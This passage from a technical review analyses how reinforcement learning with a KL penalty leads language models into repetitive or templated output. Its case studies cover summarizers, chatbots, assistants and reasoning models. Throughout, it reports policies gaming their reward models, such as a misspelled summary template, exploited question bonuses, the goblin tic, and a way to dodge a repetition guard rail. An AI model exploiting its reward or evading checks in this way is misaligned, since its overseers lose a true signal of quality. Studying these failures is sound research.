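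The measured values of α can't go straight into this formula, however. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For responses of T tokens, an average-based bias gives the exponent

1 + α/(Tβ)

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 2.14 for a reply of 10 tokens but only 1.06 for one of 200. Odds of 2 to 1 then become 4.4 to 1 for the short reply and stay close to 2 to 1 for the long one. So typicality bias explains uniform short replies well, but it explains less about long answers unless β is very small.

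A bias based on average surprisal can outweigh the KL penalty on a loop. In the worked example, the ten copies have a total surprisal of 57.4 nats over 200 tokens, or 0.29 per token, compared with 2 for ordinary text. With α = 0.57, the loop's reward would be about 0.98 higher than that of ordinary text, slightly more than its KL penalty of 0.87 at β = 0.05. People would not rate the loop that highly, since crowdworkers clearly disliked looping text when Xu and colleagues showed it to them. But a reward model learns from ordinary answers, among which likelier text tends to be preferred, and its training data may not include text repetitive enough to show where that preference ends.

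More data of the same kind doesn't remove the preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because such a reward reproduces what raters prefer. It also found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers too similar or too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

Some templates come from the examples used for fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A reward that is higher for typical text could make such a template more common, but wouldn't be its source.

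### Language-model judges and rubrics

Many developers now use a language model instead of a trained reward model to grade responses, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). These judges can favour likely text, as people do. Zhang and colleagues examined a dataset of GPT-4's preferences and found that the preferred answer was the more likely one in 57% to 60% of pairs.

Rubrics can also encourage length and repetition, because most criteria reward the presence of something, such as "Does the response list all side effects of any suggested treatment?" On such a criterion, a response can only gain by including more, and it loses nothing by repeating a point. In one set of rubrics that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, these criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight, and longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of them. Criteria that required something to be absent showed no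 such link with length, but they had little weight, and training against the rubrics made responses longer.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. In the standard method, a judge graded each story against a whole rubric covering qualities such as plot, dialogue and originality. The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories soon stopped improving. A measure of repeated n-grams rose from 11.51 in the original model to 13.58, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens.

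In their modified method, a frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories written for the same prompt, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The method also starts training with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps, giving half of the weight to the newest. The repetition score fell to 7.52, well below the original model's. Human judges preferred the new stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

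None of the 13 criteria mentions repeated wording, so the improvement didn't come from a rule against it. Motwani and colleagues blame the rise in repetition under the standard method on judges that overlook repeated words. They also found that the policy's entropy fell steadily under that method and hardly at all under theirs, and a low-entropy policy may repeat itself more regardless of what the judge notices. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether the pairwise comparisons or the changing criteria did more to reduce repetition.

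The main versions of both methods had no KL term, so the rise to 13.58 is evidence that a rubric reward can increase repetition, but it doesn't show that the KL penalty on this text would have been small. When Motwani and colleagues added a KL term to their own method, its win rate on one benchmark fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than the original model.

Both methods also sample a group of responses to each prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. If all eight stories in a group open with the same stock phrase and the judge deducts the same amount from each, subtracting the average cancels the deduction. A template that has spread to every sample can therefore persist even when the judge dislikes it. Training can remove the phrase only if the model at least occasionally writes a story without it.

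### Rewards that punish repetition

Several reward models do give lower scores to repetitive or padded text. Even the 6.7B model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the single title above the doubled one somewhat more often than the reverse, and the smaller model did so by a wide margin.

More recent reward models can penalize length too strongly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. An older model from 2023 did about as well as chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had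 the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Training against these models would reward a policy for cutting padding, and possibly for cutting useful explanation too.

Stock phrases can also lower reward. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also gave higher or lower rewards to text that resembled the style of particular language models. The effect of boilerplate on reward therefore depends on the phrase and the reward model.

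A reward model penalizes repetition most reliably when its training data includes many bad examples containing repetition. Pang and colleagues built a dataset of Sudoku grids in which 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine. During the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, outputs with such a repeat received an average reward of 0.67, while invalid outputs without one received 0.98. The policy avoided the repeat in 91% of its outputs, but 93% of those outputs were still invalid because the classifier had learned to detect little besides repetition.

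## Reported cases in summarization

Papers on summarization rarely report all three of the strength of the KL penalty, the likelihood of the text under the reference model, and what the reward favored, but a few give enough detail to work out some of what is missing. In one well-known case, the policies copied sentences from the source text, which probably incurred little KL penalty. In another, the policy used the same misspelled template for its summaries, and its KL divergence from the reference model was about 250 nats.

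### Copying whole sentences

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles in at most 75 tokens. After training with 60,000 human labels, the policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, but they rarely repeated text within a summary.

The reward did little to encourage repetition. According to the paper, labelers were instructed to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The printed instructions don't mention redundancy, so labelers may have learned this from the example comparisons they also received. Extra length didn't raise the reward, because any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 got a fixed score of −1. A policy could reach the required length by copying another sentence from the article. A copied sentence, like a repeated one, is easier to predict because it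 is already in the context, but it also gives the reader new information.

The penalty coefficient β was 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, with the reward scaled to a variance of 1. The paper reports how often summaries opened with the first three words of the source and how many out of 30 the researchers judged accurate, but it doesn't give the KL divergence these runs reached.

| Model | Same first three words, Reddit | Same first three words, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
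|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.3% | 10.4% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-2 after reinforcement learning | 28.3% | 77.6% | 26 | 29 |
| Supervised model | 1.5% | 9.4% | 8 | 19 |
| Supervised model after reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 16.6% | 11 | 20 |

The reference model for the policy in the second row was the original GPT-2, which already opened a tenth of its news summaries this way. By the formula for a habit that appears only some of the time, raising that share to 77.6% adds at least 1.2 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of at least 0.12 units of reward. On Reddit, the increase adds at least 0.6 nats.

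These minimums cover only the opening words, but the words after them probably added little to the KL divergence too. Ziegler and colleagues lowered the reference model's temperature to 0.5 for news and 0.7 for Reddit, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose that GPT-2 at its normal temperature continues a copied passage with a probability of 0.9 per token. A policy that always copied 60 tokens would then add 6.3 nats to the divergence. At a temperature of 0.7 it would add about 2.5 nats at most, and at 0.5 about 0.7. Always choosing the same sentence to copy would add more, but the paper doesn't report the figures needed to estimate how much.

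Policies that started from the supervised model copied far less, reproducing whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Yet labelers preferred the policy that copied more in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on news, so the reward would presumably have favored more copying here as well. The different starting point, together with the penalty for moving away from it, seems to have limited the copying. That fits the idea that copying spread in the other runs because it drew little penalty there. The comparison is confounded, though, because each run collected labels on its own summaries and so had its own reward model.

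### Why labelers chose copied text

Copying may be the easiest way to be accurate, since a sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The supervised models paraphrased, but they often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The original GPT-2 was accurate when it copied, so training would have reinforced the copying.

Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit and 84% on news, which accuracy alone doesn't easily explain. They even slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's own selection. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. This fits a shortcut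 that labelers shared, although the 38% and 61% figures have margins of 5 points.

Later work by Stiennon and colleagues suggests that the explanation differs between the two datasets. On news, their labelers also preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons, including 20 in which the preference was strong. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had written these summaries as "highlights" for people who could already see the headline. So the labelers' preference for the copied sentences was largely reasonable.

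Stiennon and colleagues found the reverse on Reddit posts. They trained their labelers closely and kept in regular contact with them, and these labelers rated copied sentences poorly. The earlier preference for copied Reddit posts was therefore probably a shortcut. The new policies also copied about as much as the supervised models they started from. Overlap with the post, measured by shared word pairs, was 53% for the smaller policy, 46% for the larger one, and 49% for both supervised models. The labelers don't explain the whole difference from the earlier work, because the new models were also larger and always started from supervised training. Still, the result fits the odds formula, which predicts that copying can incur little KL penalty and yet not become more common if the reward doesn't favor it.

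### A reward for likely text

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, trained a summarizer without human labels or example summaries. Their reward was

5 × coverage + 1 × fluency

To measure coverage, a program blanks out 15 keywords in the article, and a second model tries to fill them in using the summary. Coverage is the share of blanks the model fills correctly with the summary minus the share it fills correctly without it. Fluency is the log-probability of the summary under a language model trained on news, rescaled so that it usually lies between 0 and 1.

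The training had no KL penalty. A reward for log-probability looks similar, since both favor text that a language model finds likely, but the KL penalty also rewards entropy. With the same coefficient β for both, the two objectives are

- likelihood reward: average r + β × average ln ρ(y)
- KL penalty: average r + β × average ln ρ(y) + β × entropy of π

Without the entropy term, a likelihood reward can favor a loop over normal text even when r is the same for both. In the earlier worked example, ordinary 200-token answers had a surprisal of 400 nats, and ten copies of one fixed sentence had a surprisal of 57.4. With β = 0.05, the likelihood term deducts 20 units from a policy that writes varied, ordinary answers and only 2.87 from one that always writes the loop. The KL penalty deducts nothing from the first policy and 2.87 from the second. The likelihood reward also doesn't encourage variety,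 so its best policy will settle on the single highest-scoring summary of each article.

Two of the headlines that Laban and colleagues scored suggest that such a reward favors standard phrasing. "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" had a fluency score of 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap", which is phrased less conventionally, had a score of 0.16. People wrote both headlines.

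During training, the summarizer sometimes repeated itself. In one instance, it learned to write every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z". Filling the slots with names and keywords from the article gave it a small but positive coverage score, and the fixed words probably didn't hurt fluency because they are common in news. The summaries were often wrong because the people in an article hadn't necessarily talked to each other.

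The paper doesn't report how often the original model used this frame, so we can't calculate what the KL penalty for it would have been. If the original model used it once in 1,000 summaries, always using it would mean a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of 0.35 units of reward at β = 0.05. Filling one more of fifteen blanks adds 5/15, or 0.33, to the reward, so the penalty would have canceled the gain from about one keyword.

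### The guard rails

Laban and colleagues dealt with these problems by adding three rules, which they call guard rails. Each deducts 2 from the reward:

- *No repetition:* the summary contains any run of three words more than once.
- *No frame filling:* one word occupies the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. In "X talks with Y about the Z", the words "talks" and "about" would trigger this rule.
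- *Finish your sentence:* the summary reaches the length limit without an end token.

The version that wrote summaries of about 45 words had an average coverage of 0.404 and an average fluency of 0.627, for a total reward of 2.65, so a deduction of 2 for breaking one rule would take away about three quarters of it. The rules are also all-or-nothing. A summary that repeats one three-word phrase loses as much as one made up entirely of that phrase, so a summarizer that already loops gains nothing by looping less unless it stops completely.

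The frame rule compares summaries of different articles, which a KL penalty can't do. But the rule is easy to get around. "Talks" is the second word in "Merkel talks with Macron" and the third in "Angela Merkel talks with Emmanuel Macron", so mixing short and long names could keep every word below the 50% threshold.

In the final models, 2% of summaries broke the repetition rule, 2.5% broke the frame rule and 5% had no end token. Laban and colleagues don't report the rates without the rules, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The 2% figure also seems low, because three of the six complete summaries at the end of the paper repeat a three-word sequence, such as "Oak Bottle promises" or "study showed that". However, these examples illustrate particular techniques and errors, so they aren't a random sample, and the rate may be lower in the versions that write shorter summaries.

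The version that wrote 10-word summaries also learned to copy from the article, during the first two of its ten days of training, and this raised both coverage and fluency. The training used no KL penalty, so copying isn't by itself evidence that a KL penalty failed to prevent it.

### A template that cost 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against one of their earlier reward models. Labelers liked the summaries better after a little optimization, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people disliked.

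The paper prints eight summaries from a policy whose KL divergence was about 250 nats. In a typical one, somebody "stubbornly postponees" something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life "thoghtwise?". The writer then asks for change and ends with "pls halp". All eight summaries contain "???", "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought" and "pls", although the posts are about subjects as different as a broken fridge, old scars and learning gymnastics. The summaries still convey roughly what each post was about.

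KL divergence can't exceed the average surprisal of the policy's text under the reference model, so these summaries had an average surprisal of at least 250 nats. With a limit of 48 tokens, that is at least 5.2 nats per token. A policy that always wrote the same 48-token summary in ordinary English would have a KL divergence of 96 nats, at the 2 nats per token assumed earlier. So the policy's lack of variety can't fully explain the divergence, and the words themselves must have been very unlikely under the reference model.

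The self-reinforcement effect couldn't reduce the KL penalty on this template either, because the reference model scores each summary given only its own post. A phrase like "stubbornly postponees" therefore incurs the full penalty each time, no matter how many earlier summaries contained it.

The penalty must have been weak for this to be worthwhile. Against the same reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The two final policies were trained against later reward models with β = 0.05 and reached 18.0 and 14.0 nats. The paper doesn't give β for the over-optimized policy, but at 0.05 the penalty for a divergence of 250 nats would be 12.5 units of reward. In this kind of reward model, a lead of 12.5 corresponds to predicted odds of about 270,000 to 1 that people will prefer the summary, so β was probably much smaller.

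The paper doesn't analyze why the reward model scored the frame highly. One possible reason is that about two thirds of the posts came from relationship forums, where a stubborn partner, a failed compromise and a plea for help would fit many stories. A later reward model of the same size gave higher scores to summaries with an out-of-place "What should I do?" at the end, and "pls halp" could be an extreme version of that. Some of the 250 nats of divergence may also not have increased the reward. Stiennon and colleagues found that picking the best of many samples gave summaries of similar quality at the same reward with much less divergence. Even picking the best of 512 has a divergence of only 5.2 nats.

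A developer would easily notice a template of this kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a very large KL can point to a bug or a broken model, and 250 nats is more than ten times the KL of the final policies. A template that adds little KL would be much harder to notice. The final policies may have had one, since four of the summaries that the paper prints from them end with a question that begins "What can I do to". The supervised model ended one of its summaries with "What can I do?", so this phrase probably added little KL. But the four summaries cover only two posts, both of which contain the words "what can I do", and the policies' printed summaries of other posts end differently.

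### Longer, vaguer and narrower summaries

Using several reward models instead of one is a common remedy for reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Helping or Herding?* on the same Reddit task, with a KL penalty. They combined five reward models, each built on a language model they had pretrained separately. The combination gave better results than a single reward model, but the summaries still doubled in length during training, as did the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post.

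Eisenstein and colleagues interpret the second change as more copying, but the copied proportion may not have changed much, because a summary that is twice as long tends to share a longer sequence with its post. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more from their posts, and training greatly amplified both tendencies. The researchers track these changes over training steps, not against KL, so we can't tell how much of the divergence the changes account for.

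All five reward models mistakenly rewarded these features, so combining them didn't help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking and derives how fast the benefit grows with the number of models, but averaging can only cancel errors on which the models differ.

On another task, Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries of news articles for being factually consistent with the source. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary has fewer details to get wrong, and the KL penalty for writing vaguely need not be large. If 60% of the reference model's summaries contained no numbers, a policy could avoid numbers entirely with a KL divergence of only about 0.5 nats.

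*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarize information about users so that another model could predict their actions. When the reward was the log-probability of the correct prediction, the summaries narrowed to the users' activities and included little from other sources. This reward favors content that makes the predictor more confident in the correct answer, whereas the fluency score in *The Summary Loop* measures how likely the summary itself is. The prediction reward can therefore make summaries alike in substance without making their wording more predictable.

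*SUMONE* (2026) uses a reward much like coverage. A model reconstructs hidden parts of an AI agent's history from a summary. Its developers expected this reward alone to favor summaries that were too long, so they added a length penalty. Laban and colleagues had found the same tendency in human-written summaries, where length and coverage before the subtraction had a correlation of 0.56.

In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries earned a higher reward for matching the topics of their sources, which a policy could exploit by repeating topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and found no such pattern. They attribute this partly to a length penalty, which encourages the policy to stop before it starts looping. With none found in 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

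### Which patterns were cheap

The table sorts the main cases by what the pattern probably cost under the KL penalty.

| Pattern | KL penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences (Ziegler and colleagues) | β of 0.1 and 0.03, KL not reported | Probably cheap |
| Closing question "What can I do to" (Stiennon and colleagues) | 14 and 18 nats in total | Probably cheap, if it is a template at all |
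| "Stubbornly postponees" frame (Stiennon and colleagues) | About 250 nats in total | Costly |
| Repetition and "X talks with Y about the Z" (Laban and colleagues) | None | Undetermined |
| Longer summaries with more copied text (Eisenstein and colleagues) | In force | Undetermined |
| Short summaries without numbers (Eisenstein and colleagues) | In force | Undetermined, but plausibly cheap |

None of the patterns that probably incur little KL penalty is a loop or a repeated sentence. The tight length limits may be part of the reason, because a loop incurs most of its penalty at the start, and a summary of 50 or 75 tokens leaves little room to benefit from later copies, which add little penalty.

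Most of these cases lack a measurement of the pattern's per-token surprisal under the reference model. Researchers could measure it fairly easily on the Reddit task, because Stiennon and colleagues released their smaller models and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced their training with Pythia, a family of open models.

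## Reported cases in dialogue, assistants and reasoning models

Outside summarization, most of the reported repetitive text is templated. Examples include a chatbot's stock polite phrases, an assistant's repeated mentions of one creature, and reasoning generic enough to fit any puzzle. Several of these patterns became more common during training with a KL penalty, and a rough calculation suggests that they required little divergence from the reference model.

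### Cheerful chatbots

Generic replies were a familiar fault of chatbots before anyone added a KL penalty to their training. In 2016, Li and colleagues described neural chatbots that said "I don't know" in response to almost anything because they had been trained to imitate human conversation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to discourage these replies, with hand-written rewards for qualities such as how easy a reply is to answer.

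Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots to please their users, with and without a KL penalty. People had talked to more than 40 earlier chatbots, which left a record of 14,232 user messages and replies. The new models learned from this fixed record and didn't talk to anyone until training was over. The reward combined signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, more words typed and the number of times the user wrote "ha", with a bonus for asking questions. The objective was

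(average reward)/c − KL(π‖ρ)

where ρ was the original chatbot. Multiplying by c gives the objective used so far, with c in the place of β.

Without the penalty, the policy asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. In the printed conversation, it responds to both "hey, what's up?" and a thank-you with "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", and it pads another reply with "you are so good for you... you are so good". With the penalty, the language is realistic but relentlessly nice. Two of the three printed replies have the form "I'm …, but I'm glad to see …", and one of them apologizes when there is nothing to apologize for.

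People rated the chatbots on a seven-point scale, with margins of error of about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| KL penalty (three versions) | 2.33 to 2.60 | 3.24 to 3.73 | 2.82 to 3.42 |
| KL penalty, rewarded only for asking questions | 2.29 | 4.31 | 3.31 |

The last row involves the same bonus for questions that the unpenalized policy had exploited. A penalized policy can also ask a question every time without diverging much from the original chatbot, since questions are common in conversation. If the original chatbot asked one in a third of its replies, always asking one would add only 1.1 nats to the KL divergence. The penalty mainly affects which questions the policy asks, because nonsensical ones are very unlikely under the original chatbot.

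The unpenalized policy also failed partly because it learned from a fixed dataset. It had to estimate the value of replies that don't appear in the data, and models trained this way tend to overestimate such replies. If the policy had talked to people during training, it would at least have found out how they react to "where did you say to me?" The KL penalty kept the policy near replies for which the estimates were more reliable, so the comparison overstates how much reward hacking the penalty prevented.

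Users reacted more positively to the new chatbots than to the original one, but they didn't rate the conversations as better. Jaques and colleagues also found that every model trained on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive. This style looks like a template that the reward favored and the KL penalty didn't prevent. "I'm sorry, but" and "I'm glad to see" are stock phrases in film dialogue, which was part of the earlier chatbots' training data, so the original model probably assigned them a high likelihood.

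### Stock reassurance in assistants

In 2022, Anthropic researchers reported a related pattern in their paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model's judgments replace human ones about which answers are harmful. Models they trained for too long added stock reassurance to most of their replies. Reassurance suits some conversations, so a reference model presumably offers it sometimes. If the reference model did so in one reply in 50, a trained model that always did so would have a KL divergence from it of at least 3.9 nats.

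In the same year Perez and colleagues trained a model to write questions that would provoke offensive answers from a chatbot. Despite a KL penalty, the policy put the same word into most of its questions. Raising a word's frequency from one question in 1,000 to three in four takes at least 4.6 nats of KL divergence, which is below the totals that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their storytelling experiments. Both habits could therefore have required fairly little divergence. However, the starting rates are guesses, and a word that the reference model used once in a million questions would have required about 9.8 nats.

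### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" to a particular reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. A later check found that responses using the "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without the setting.

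The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI compared the rewards for responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for responses with the words. Few reports on templated text test the reward this directly.

OpenAI doesn't mention a KL penalty, but one of ordinary strength would hardly have limited the use of "goblin". If the reference model uses the word in one response in 10,000, a 175% rise adds about 0.0001 nats to the divergence, and even a rise to one response in 100 adds only 0.04. By the odds formula, a reward advantage of about β (0.05 at β = 0.05) is enough for the 175% rise. A tic that appears in a small share of responses can therefore become several times as common while adding very little to the KL penalty.

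The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without them. Supervised fine-tuning then made these mentions more common still. Developers reuse responses from reinforcement learning as training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If a model fine-tuned on such examples becomes the next reference model, the KL penalty does not discourage mentions of goblins, because the reference model already produces them.

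In March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting. This increase is good evidence that the tic no longer depended on the original instructions. For its coding tool, Codex, the company added an instruction that discourages mentioning goblins.

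### When the reference model can't do the task

A KL penalty might also cause repetition. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suggest that this happened in CommonGen, a task in which a model has to write a sentence using all of a few given concepts. Given "dog, frisbee, catch, throw", it might write "The dog catches the frisbee that the boy throws." They trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, on rewards such as word overlap with human-written sentences. When training began from the pretrained model, the policy learned to repeat parts of its input, both in CommonGen and in a task that involved describing the contents of a table.

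When they fine-tuned T5 on example sentences first, this behavior became much less of a problem. They explain that the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model, and therefore toward nonsense if the reference model is bad at the task. The odds formula shows how this could work. If the pretrained model is 1,000 times as likely to repeat the concepts as to write a proper sentence, sentences need a reward advantage of β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, to become as common as repetition. If fine-tuning reverses these odds, repetition needs that advantage instead.

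The size of that effect depends on β, which started at 0.001 or 0.01 in these experiments. A controller then adjusted β to bring the divergence toward a target. At the starting values, 6.9β is 0.007 or 0.07. Most of the rewards were overlap scores between 0 and 1, so the reward for a good sentence could plausibly offset that disadvantage, unless the controller raised β much higher.

There are two other possible causes. First, overlap scores give partial credit for a bare list of concepts, because the human-written sentences contain the same words. Ramamurthy and colleagues evidently saw this problem, since they deducted 1 for overlap with the prompt. Second, the policy may write proper sentences too rarely for training to reinforce them, even though they earn more.

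Supervised fine-tuning would help with all three problems, because it gave the policy both a better starting point and a better reference model. Separating these two effects would require a run that starts from the fine-tuned model but measures the KL penalty against the pretrained one, and another that does the reverse. The experiment shows that a supervised start matters for this task, but not how much of the benefit comes from the penalty.

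Removing the penalty does not always help. In another of their tasks, GPT-2 continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive sentiment. Its sentiment score rose from 0.49 before training to 0.60 with the penalty and 0.84 without it, but they attribute the 0.84 to reward hacking. The original model could already write reviews, so keeping the trained model close to it helped.

### Reasoning that fits every puzzle

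Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied models that write out reasoning before each action in tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In many of their runs, the reasoning about any one puzzle stayed varied but gradually stopped depending on which puzzle the model was given. They call this template collapse.

Two quantities distinguish it from an ordinary loss of variety. X is everything in the model's context before it starts to reason, and Z is the reasoning it then writes.

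- *Conditional entropy*, H(Z|X), is the average surprisal of the reasoning given its own context. It measures how varied the reasoning is when the model faces the same situation many times.
- *Mutual information*, I(X;Z), is the average amount by which knowing the context reduces the surprisal of the reasoning. It is zero if the reasoning reveals nothing about the context.

Together they make up the total entropy of the reasoning:

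H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

Suppose there are four equally common puzzles, and for each one the model picks at random from four pieces of reasoning. The conditional entropy of the reasoning given the puzzle, H(Z|X), is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, whether each puzzle has its own four pieces or all puzzles share the same four. The mutual information between puzzle and reasoning, I(X;Z), is 1.39 nats in the first case and zero in the second. Developers who monitor entropy usually monitor H(Z|X), which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

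To estimate mutual information, Wang and colleagues take each piece of reasoning from a training batch and compute its probability under every prompt in the batch. They then count how often the reasoning is most probable under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, this would happen 1.6% of the time if the reasoning were unrelated to the prompt.

One of their comparisons shows that entropy can be misleading. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban twice, once in the usual way and once with a filter that skips uninformative puzzles. Both rows give the values at the point where the model solved the most puzzles.

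| Training | Puzzles solved | Reasoning matched to its prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Filter | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |

The run with higher entropy performed worse, so high entropy was not a reliable sign of healthy reasoning. Across many runs, mutual information was a better predictor of success, though a modest one. Its best measure had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while entropy had a weak negative correlation of −0.11 to −0.14. In one exception, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. This setup kept every puzzle but trained only on the best and worst attempts at each.

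Template collapse also tended to shorten the reasoning, unlike cases in which a policy repeats itself in its chain of thought because longer responses receive higher reward.

### Whether the KL penalty causes template collapse

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. When all attempts at a puzzle earn nearly the same reward, training has little basis for preferring one to another. They prove that the part of the gradient that comes from the reward can't be larger than

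√(variance of the reward for this prompt) × C

where C depends on the policy but not on the reward. They also measured the gradient from the KL and entropy terms and found it about equally large for all prompts. On puzzles where the rewards hardly vary, these two terms therefore dominate. In their view, the terms act in the same way whatever the input, and so wash out the differences between prompts.

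This description fits an entropy bonus better than a KL penalty. An entropy bonus, here with a coefficient of 0.001, acts on every prompt regardless of its content. A KL penalty pulls the policy toward what the reference model would write in response to each prompt, which normally depends on the prompt. The paper proves in an appendix that if the policy is close enough to the reference model on every prompt, its mutual information must also be close to the reference model's.

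The gradient measurements combine the KL and entropy terms, so they can't show which one causes the problem. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of each term separately, conditional entropy changed more than mutual information did. A stronger KL penalty mostly kept the policy near its reference without making its reasoning more specific. These results are some evidence that the penalty is neither the main cause of the problem nor a fix for it.

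A moderate penalty can't rule out template collapse either. Suppose there are 64 equally common puzzles, and for each one the reference model writes generic reasoning a tenth of the time and reasoning that identifies the puzzle the rest of the time. The mutual information between puzzle and reasoning is then 0.9 × ln 64, or 3.7 nats. A policy that always writes generic reasoning has a mutual information of zero, yet its divergence from the reference model is only −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. If there are many ways to write generic reasoning, the policy can use all of them, so its conditional entropy need not fall. The appendix's guarantee doesn't exclude this case because, according to the accompanying remark, the bound is too loose to be useful for something as varied as language.

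The more promising remedy is the filter, which ranks the prompts at each step by how much their rewards vary and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. With PPO, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. The filter helped less or not at all where rewards varied about equally on all prompts, because it then discards useful data too.

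### A measured shift in wording

In most of these cases, the KL penalty's expected effect on a pattern has to be guessed. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, ran an experiment that allows an actual prediction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. For most events, two versions of the sentence were equally correct and one was a token shorter, as with "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was

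R(x, y) = (1 if the sentence is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

and they tried four values of λ, each with β = 0 and with β = 0.04.

If the long version has Δ more tokens, the odds formula gives

ln[π*(short)/π*(long)] = ln[ρ(short)/ρ(long)] + λΔ/β

Suppose the original model uses each version half the time. With β = 0.04 and a difference of one token, the best policy uses the short version 56% of the time at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1. The training used the K3 estimator in the loss, which would lower the last figure to about 84%. Without a KL penalty, any advantage makes the short version universal if training continues long enough.

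Without the KL penalty, models trained with any of the three values of λ above zero left out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions they were trained on. With the penalty, they left it out gradually more often as λ increased. The penalty therefore worked much as the theory predicts, preserving some of the original mix of wordings without blocking the shift toward omitting "that". Human writers also use both versions, and they tend to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

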